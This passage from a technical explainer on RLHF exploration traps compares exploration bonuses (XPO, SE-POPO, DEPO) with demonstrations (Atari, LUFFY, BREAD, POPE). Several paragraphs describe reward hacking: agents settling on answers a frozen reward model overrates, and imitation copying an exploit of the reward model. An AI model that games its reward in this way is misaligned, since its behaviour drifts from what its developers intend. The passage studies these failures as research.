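Even if a bonus leads the agent to produce the right answers, judges may learn little about those answers by comparing them with much weaker ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that leads its opponent by 5 points wins 99.3% of the time, and one that leads by 6 points wins 99.8%. Telling these two answers apart takes about 1,500 comparisons (at two standard errors). If the leads are 10 and 11 points, it takes about 220,000. In either case the two answers differ by one point, and comparing them directly takes only about 19 comparisons.

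XPO keeps comparing new answers with answers from the original reference model. Once the policy has improved, nearly every new answer wins, so a win gives little information about which of the new answers is best. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this as the reason the sample requirements of earlier online methods, including XPO, grow exponentially with the range of the rewards.

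Their method, SE-POPO, makes two changes. The bonus uses the predicted probability of winning a comparison, which can't exceed 1, instead of the reward itself. And the opponent improves along with the policy:

1. Start with the reference model as the opponent.
2. Train the policy for a number of rounds against this opponent, with the bonus.
3. Make the result the new opponent, and repeat.

Each repetition improves the opponent by at least a roughly constant amount, so the number of repetitions only has to grow in proportion to the reward range. Chen and colleagues proved a bound on the total number of samples that grows with the seventh power of the range. Doubling the range multiplies this bound by 128, but this is far better than exponential growth. The proof assumes that the probability of winning is a linear function of known features.

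In an experiment with three rounds of training, changing only the source of the second answer in each comparison made some difference. Plain DPO's win rate against the original model rose from 87.0% after the second round to 91.2% after the third when both answers came from the latest policy, and from 86.8% to 89.4% when one came from the original model. The complete method scored 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, compared with 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for DPO. The differences were smaller on new prompts like those used in training, where the win rates were 73.3% for the complete method, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO.

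When an assistant guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know, it is easy to find a close comparison for a clumsy admission, because the guess can be used. Someone has to compare the two directly. Judges who only see clumsy admissions next to polished ones will keep preferring the polished ones, and their labels can't be used to tell whether a clumsy admission is better than a guess.

The newest of these methods, DEPO, directs the bonus to comparisons that nobody has made yet. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a problem close to how a trap forms. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they argue that a policy can quickly stop producing a type of answer after a few bad judgements, leaving the mistake uncorrected for many rounds.

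DEPO turns every answer into a list of 512 numbers by averaging the reference model's internal representations and compressing the result. The difference between two answers' lists, ψ, describes a comparison. The method adds up what past comparisons have covered in a matrix,

V = λI + Σ ψψᵀ,

where λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The bonus for a new comparison is then proportional to

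√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ).

This value is large if the learner has learned little from past comparisons about the difference between the two answers. If λ is 1 and ψ has length 1, the value is 1 before any such comparison and 0.1 after 99 of them.

Comparisons involving one answer also reduce the bonus for similar answers. With the features of the three-answer example, many comparisons between clumsy admissions and guesses would reduce the bonus for comparing a polished admission with a guess by about two thirds, even if no judge had ever seen a polished admission. This is sensible if the judges' verdict on clumsy admissions also applies to polished ones, but if they dislike only the clumsiness, the bonus shrinks before anyone has checked how they judge a polished admission.

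After three rounds, DEPO scored 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.1% for the previous method's bonus, and its comparisons covered a wider range of differences between answers. It also helped a coding model whose labels came from running its programs on test cases. With DEPO, the model solved 18.8% of medium-difficulty problems at the first attempt, against 14.5% with DPO and about 15% with the two older bonus methods. On hard problems, it gained only one percentage point over DPO. Zhang and colleagues, like the other groups, did not test whether the bonus corrected the underrating of a particular kind of answer.

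### When the agent prefers the trap

An agent's other rewards can outweigh an exploration bonus. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, using Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent has to complete a long series of moves before it earns any reward. They gave the agent written instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder" and "jump to grab the key", and extra reward for following them. They also gave it a novelty bonus, using the random-network method described above.

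Hand-written programs read the agent's position from the game and rewarded the agent either correctly or with deliberate mistakes, which allowed exact control over the errors. The agent succeeded if it left through the right door.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No bonus, no instruction reward | 0% |
| Bonus only | 100% |
| Correct instruction reward only | 100% |
| Bonus and correct instruction reward | 100% |
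| Bonus, plus small rewards for merely coming near each goal | 73.3% |
| Bonus, plus rewards for instructions followed in the wrong order | 16.7% |

In the last case, the agent kept pursuing the reward for the final instruction, "walk left to the door", without having fetched the key that opens it. Completing all the instructions would still have earned the most reward. The novelty bonus alone had been enough to solve the task, but here it didn't get the agent away from the door within the training budget.

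Overrated states caused this trap, so it resembles the grid with the rewarding pit more than the chain. With the bonus alone, the agent received no reward for any intermediate step and still succeeded every time. The bonus was therefore enough when rewards were missing, but not when they were given to the wrong states. The chain's error is more severe than a missing reward because it makes advancing worse than doing nothing. The experiment didn't include penalties of that kind.

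The same problem appeared with real learned rewards from models that compare images with text. In a task where agents visit objects in the right order, agents with only a novelty bonus scored 55.5. Adding either of two learned rewards reduced this to 17.3 or 30.9, so the bonus did not make up for the faulty rewards. The researchers then changed the learned rewards so that agents received them only once, only above a high threshold, and in smaller amounts for instructions that seemed to be fulfilled all the time. With the bonus and the repaired rewards, agents scored 57.7 and 56.2.

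### What a bonus costs

A bonus can distract the agent from the task. Suppose the chain had a side room where every move looked as new as an advance but carried no penalty. A move there would give 0.05 more reward than an advance, however large the bonus, so an agent that rarely finishes would learn to stay in the side room. If the bonus rewards prediction errors, an agent could keep watching a screen of random static indefinitely, because it can never learn to predict the static.

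In language models, an exploration bonus can lead to longer answers. After three rounds, answers from models trained with XPO and SE-POPO were about 4% longer than answers from models trained with DPO, and Chen and colleagues think the bonus terms encourage this. A judge that favours long answers would then overrate these methods.

The strength of the bonus also needs careful tuning. When Zhang and colleagues doubled DEPO's bonus weight from its best value, its win rate on familiar kinds of prompts fell from 74.1% to 72.4%, about the same as DPO without a bonus. Li, Oh and Li got stable results when their bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth the size of the main training objective, and worse results when it was larger. The chain's threshold suggests that a bonus that small may be too weak to reverse a strong underrating.

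Zhang and colleagues also found that scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, dropped after the second round of training. They suggested that exploration can do temporary harm, but their figures make this doubtful, because DPO, which had no bonus, fell by about two points, while DEPO fell by less than one.

A more serious risk is that the bonus leads the agent to answers that the reward model scores wrongly. The reward models that Dai and colleagues tested were unreliable on answers with unfamiliar tokens, and an exploration bonus encourages such answers. If the reward model is frozen, the agent can settle on an overrated answer and will keep giving it after the bonus has faded, so an attempt to escape an exploration trap can end in reward hacking.

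New labels make this risk easier to manage, because judges can correct an inflated score once the policy produces the answer. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO) accordingly tilts the reward towards answers that might turn out to be valuable while new comparisons are coming in. When the data are fixed, it reverses the sign and tilts the reward against those answers.

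## When do demonstrations get the agent out?

A demonstration is a recorded example of good behaviour, such as an expert's run through a game or a well-put admission of ignorance. Developers can train the agent to imitate it before reinforcement learning begins, so that its policy starts nearer the target. They can also keep it in the training data, so that the agent keeps learning from it alongside its own attempts, or train the reward model on it as an example of what should score well.

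Of the three uses of demonstrations, only teaching the reward model corrects the scores. The other two leave the clumsy admission at −1 and try to get the agent past it. That can be enough because the effect of a wrong score depends on the policy that training starts from, as Shang and colleagues emphasise, and imitation changes that policy.

### Getting past the turning point

In the ten-step chain, the demonstration is ten advances in a row. Imitation raises the log-probability of that sequence by an amount that depends on how unlikely the agent is to take each step, not on the rewards. With a learning rate of 0.01, imitation raises p from 0.5 to the turning point at 0.73 in about 27 updates, while an exploration bonus of 0.1 needs about 1,000.

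If imitation stops slightly too early, training on the learned reward undoes it. At p = 0.7 the agent finishes one attempt in 35, up from one in 1,024, so a developer might well conclude that the imitation had worked. Training on the learned reward then brings p back to 0.5 within about 2,100 updates and continues to push the agent towards quitting.

In the three-answer policy, suppose demonstrations have changed the starting mixture but the learned scores are the same as before:

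| Start (polished, clumsy, guess) | Polished answer's effect on its own logit | Carry-over from the clumsy answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50%, 45% | +0.173 | −0.322 | −0.149 |
| 40%, 15%, 45% | +0.756 | −0.244 | +0.512 |

The sign reverses, and the policy then learns the polished admission. It can't return to guessing, because its average learned score is now 0.16, a guess scores −0.2, and small exact gradient steps never lower the average. This suggests a rough test for enough imitation, which the agent passes if it already earns more learned reward than it would from the default alone. The test is stricter than necessary. In the chain it requires p above about 0.87, although 0.73 is enough.

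Real imitation wouldn't produce exactly that mixture. Polished and clumsy admissions share features, so copying polished ones at first makes clumsy ones more common too. By the time imitation has raised polished admissions from 5% to 19%, clumsy ones have risen from 50% to 69% and guesses have fallen to 12%. Training on the learned reward still succeeds from that point.

Developers who keep the demonstration in the training data don't have to judge when to stop using it. In the chain, adding 0.013 times the demonstration's log-probability to the expected reward makes the slope positive at every p. In the three-answer policy, if one answer in every eight is a polished demonstration and the learner treats it like one of its own samples, the polished answer's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.11.

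Training the reward model on demonstrations is less straightforward. In the chain, a developer could take short clips from the demonstration and label each one as better than a clip of the agent quitting. Most of these labels are false under the true reward, which is 0 for an advance that doesn't finish the task. But they raise the reward model's score for an advance, and the agent needs that score to be higher.

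The same method may not work for the guessing assistant. If the labels rank a polished admission above whatever the assistant produced, the reward model learns that polished admissions are better than clumsy ones and better than guesses. It still doesn't learn whether a clumsy admission is better than a guess, which is the comparison it gets wrong. Someone would also have to supply clumsy admissions, ranked above guesses. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that the usual recipe, which trains on demonstrations first and preferences afterwards, has no clear way to use such rankings, and that the later training can lose information that only the demonstrations contained.

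### Nine Atari games

The closest test with a learned reward is *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. The agents' reward came from a model trained on comparisons between 1.7-second clips of play. In most runs, a program that knew the game score made the comparisons, up to 6,800 over 50 million steps. An expert game tester supplied three to nine demonstrations per game.

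The agents used a form of Q-learning and drew on demonstrations in all three ways. They imitated the expert before training, kept the expert's moves permanently in their stored experience, and received an extra penalty whenever they rated another move above the expert's. In some runs, the researchers also paired clips of the agents' early play with clips from the demonstrations and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better, which produced up to 1,000 extra comparisons without taking any human time.

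Without demonstrations, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, two games where points are rare. On Hero, more comparisons didn't help. Demonstrations improved results on all three games and on Q\*bert, where an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, made a significant difference, and half of them worked about as well as the full set.

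The scores below come from runs with 6,800 comparisons and the automatic labels. The last column shows results for the same kind of agent trained on the actual game score.

| Game | Expert's average | Demonstrations and learned reward | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
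| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |

In Private Eye, pure imitation did well, but adding a reward model trained on preferences made the agent much worse, even though the agent had started from the demonstrations and still had them in its data. Also using the demonstrations to label clips fixed the problem. So in at least one game, getting the agent to the right place wasn't enough, and the reward model had to learn from the expert too.

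The analysis of the reward models suggests why. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, most pairs of clips contained no points, so the program labelled them as equally good. The reward models fitted these labels closely, but the labels gave little information about the long stretches between rewards. The automatic labels do cover those stretches, because they rank the expert's clip higher whether or not it contains any points. This explanation is an inference, since Ibarz and colleagues didn't check whether the original reward model had underrated the steps on the way to a reward or overrated something else.

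Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, a racing game where the expert was weak. Agents without demonstrations scored about 1,600 with the full set of comparisons, against 1,200 for agents with demonstrations and automatic labels. In Breakout, the automatic labels hurt because the expert never used the best strategy, tunnelling through the wall and bouncing the ball behind it.

### How much imitation is needed

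Language-model developers routinely fine-tune a model on example answers before reinforcement learning. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked how much of this supervised training is necessary, using seven text-generation datasets and models that are small by today's standards.

In three of the datasets, the reward variance was close to zero on many prompts because the model's likely answers all scored about equally badly. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone did not improve the average training reward, which stayed at about 0.10. Supervised training raised it to 0.49.

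Razin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed only a little supervised training first. With 1% of the example answers and 40% of the usual supervised steps, it reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for randomness did not improve on ordinary reinforcement learning.

Their theory explains the difference for a simple linear model. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward on a prompt at the start of training. Reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to 1/σ² to make the correct answer the most likely one, while supervised training needs time at most proportional to log(1/σ). If σ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, 1/σ² grows a hundredfold, while log(1/σ) doubles.

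These results are encouraging if demonstrations are expensive, but they concern flat rewards. A trapped agent's reward pushes it away from the better behaviour, so imitation has to carry it past the point where the reward starts to rise again, as well as give it something to learn from. Most of the rewards in the experiments measured overlap with a reference text, and none were learned from human feedback.

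### Expert solutions among the model's own

More recent work keeps expert solutions in the training data during reinforcement learning. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, a form of GRPO for mathematics problems. The model writes seven solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, supplies an eighth. An answer checker provides right-or-wrong rewards.

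This automatically reduces the expert's influence as the model succeeds more often. If all seven of the model's attempts fail, the average reward is 1/8, so the expert solution has an advantage of 0.875. If four succeed, its advantage is only 0.375, and the model's own correct solutions have the same advantage.

A simpler version of LUFFY stalled because the model learned mainly from the parts of the expert's solution it was already likely to write. The update for a token with probability π was roughly proportional to π, so unlikely tokens had little effect on training. LUFFY replaces π in the objective with π/(π + 0.1), which makes the update about eight times as large for a token with a probability of 1%.

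LUFFY scored an average of 50.1 on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 45.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 48.2 for supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. The two-stage approach scored 44.8 on tests outside mathematics, compared with 57.8 for LUFFY, and took about 70% more computing time. On a hard set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B's reward collapsed to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but kept improving with LUFFY.

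The method might also work with a learned reward that causes a trap. In a trap, the target behaviour has the highest learned score, so a demonstration of it always has a positive advantage and the method would reinforce it. A demonstration of a clumsy admission would have a negative advantage, so the method would train the model to avoid it.

### Starting partway through a solution

An expert can also do the first part of the task and leave the rest to the agent. If every episode in the chain begins after the fifth advance, five penalties remain, and at p = 0.5 the agent finishes once in 32 attempts. The slope is +0.13, so p rises. Because all steps share one p, the agent also gets better at the steps it skipped. If every episode begins after the fourth advance instead, the slope is exactly zero. If half of the episodes start from the beginning, the expert has to make the first six advances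 in the other half for the average slope to be positive at p = 0.5.

*BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to small language models. When every attempt at a problem fails, the method gives the model the beginning of an expert solution as a hint. It starts with half the solution, then shortens the hint if all attempts succeed and lengthens it if all fail, until only some succeed.

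They also analysed a chain of K positions in which the expert jumps several positions at a time but the learner can only take single steps. The learner can't copy the jumps, so imitation teaches it nothing. If it begins by moving at random, it needs attempts of about K² steps to have a fair chance of reaching the end. Starting the learner near the end and moving its start back one expert position at a time reduces this to roughly K steps, if the size of the jumps is fixed.

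On NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of mathematics problems, a three-billion-parameter model reached 64.7% accuracy with BREAD, 53.7% with supervised training followed by GRPO, and 47.5% with ordinary GRPO. On the easier MATH problems, BREAD did no better than supervised training followed by GRPO.

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in 128 attempts. For each, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that led to at least one success. They trained the model on equal numbers of the original problems and versions that included the opening. The model learned to continue from the human text, not to reproduce it.

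| Training | Hard problems solved at the first attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| With partial solutions | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| The same, with partial solutions | 14.0% | 36.4% |
| Supervised training on complete human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |

Partial solutions helped most when the training set also contained many easy problems. Without these hints, the model kept improving on problems it could already solve, which held back its progress on the others. The supervised result shows that a solution can be a useful hint even if it is bad to copy. Human solutions are short and polished, unlike the model's usual long reasoning.

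Qu and colleagues suspected that practice with hints helps the model solve problems without them because, while working from a hint, the model goes back over the earlier steps and so learns about them too. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them, as they had predicted.

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, found that a model can supply its own demonstrations. They took 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed on all 512 attempts, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They then trained the model from points 40% to 80% of the way through these solutions, as well as from the beginning. Even including the computation used in the search, this method needed half as much computation as supervised training followed by reinforcement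 learning to reach the same training accuracy, and its final accuracy was more than 45 percentage points higher.

The model could move away from the strategies it was shown. On one problem, more than half of the partial solutions mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and about 90% of the model's continuations did too at first. That share fell steadily during training, while another approach, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of continuations, became more common. An imperfect demonstration therefore need not limit what the agent learns, as long as better strategies earn higher rewards.

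All four methods used answer checkers, which score all failures alike, so no intermediate answer can score below the default. The experiments therefore test whether demonstrations help a model find rare successes, but not whether they can overcome a learned reward that scores intermediate behaviour below the default.

### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Other recent methods do use demonstrations to train the reward model. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a critic learns to distinguish expert answers from the model's own, while the model learns to write answers that the critic classifies as an expert's. This training doesn't need an answer checker. Such a critic could help with a trap if it rated clumsy admissions of not knowing as more expert-like than guesses. But it could instead learn only that neither comes from an expert.

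*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared two rewards of this kind with supervised training on the same demonstrations, using three models and three sets of questions. One reward gave a single score per answer, and the other gave scores at intervals along the reasoning. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% with the single score and 78.8% with the interval scores. It reached 70.1% with supervised training and 89.0% when trained with a checker that had the correct answers.

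The single score did better than the interval scores in seven of the nine comparisons, though some of the differences were small. With Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the interval scores gave 36.6%, well below the 47.2% from supervised training. One possible reason is that scores for intermediate steps are harder to learn from demonstrations. These results alone can't establish that, but it would matter a great deal for traps if true.

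### Demonstrations or bonuses?

A demonstration has to come from a person or model that can already do the task, whereas an exploration bonus needs only a measure of what is unfamiliar or uncertain. The advantage of a demonstration is that it shows the agent which behaviours to try, while a bonus rewards all unfamiliar behaviours, including many that don't help with the task.

The difference matters most when success is extremely rare. The general exploratory bonus helped on mathematics problems that a model had failed to solve in two attempts. On much harder problems, Qu and colleagues tried a cruder bonus that rewarded randomness in choosing the next word. It made no more of the problems solvable than ordinary training did, and the model's output became increasingly random. Partial solutions did help. No one seems to have tried the better kinds of bonus on problems this hard.

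Demonstrations can also take little human time. At the rates that Ibarz and colleagues used, the 6,800 comparisons would take a person about nine hours, while the five demonstrations of Private Eye amount to about twelve minutes of play. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

A novelty bonus can be a better choice than demonstrations when the agent has to learn how to search. In MysteryPath, for example, a demonstrator who already knew the hidden path would never fall, so an agent that copied them would learn nothing about testing tiles. Useful demonstrations would have to come from someone who didn't know the path, whereas the novelty bonuses worked without any demonstrations.

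Developers can combine demonstrations with an exploration bonus. In the chain, imitation that stops at p = 0.7 isn't enough to get the agent out of the trap, but from there the agent needs only about a fifth of the bonus it would need at p = 0.5.

### When demonstrations fail

There may be no demonstration, because nobody has seen the target behaviour or can produce it. Sampling can sometimes supply one, as it did for Setlur and colleagues. When a learned reward causes the trap, the highest-scoring of many samples is a reasonable choice of demonstration, since the reward model ranks the target correctly. In the chain, the agent could imitate a single lucky finish as often as necessary. But the top-scoring sample may exploit a flaw in the reward model, and imitating it would then teach the agent the exploit.

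A weak expert may leave the agent below the turning point. If a demonstrator in the chain advances only 70% of the time, an agent that imitates every attempt reaches p = 0.7 and then slides back. Imitating only the successful attempts, about one in 35, solves this because each consists of ten advances. Selection can't help if the expert never shows the better behaviour, as in Breakout.

An expert can also be too far ahead of the learner. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on much stronger models' reasoning about 1,000 difficult questions. Its accuracy fell from 49.4% to between 40.8% and 42.6% on MATH, and from 25.8% to as low as 12.1% on difficult science questions. Even small mismatches between the demonstrations and what the agent sees can matter. When Ibarz and colleagues blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the two, the agents' scores dropped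 to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

Finally, if the reward model continues to underrate the demonstrated behaviour, imitation before training has no more lasting effect than a temporary bonus. With the chain's penalty at 0.2 per advance, even an agent that had copied the demonstration almost perfectly, with p at 0.99, would face a slope of about −1.2. Keeping the demonstration in the data with a much larger weight could stop the agent from drifting away, but it would then be imitating behaviour that its reward penalises.

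Something similar may have happened in the Atari study. When the researchers gradually removed the extra penalty for departing from the expert's moves, agents improved in Enduro, where the expert was weak. But their scores fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so the learned reward was not enough to maintain what they had learned from the demonstrations.

In some runs, people labelled the clips instead of the program. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game takes no points away for dying. The agent became passive and did much worse than with the program's labels, despite having the expert's demonstrations both at the start and throughout training. Labelling mistakes contributed to the poor result, and no one checked whether completing the level still had the highest learned score. But the agent stopped trying because its judges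 disliked failed attempts, which is very close to an exploration trap, and imitation alone did not get it out.
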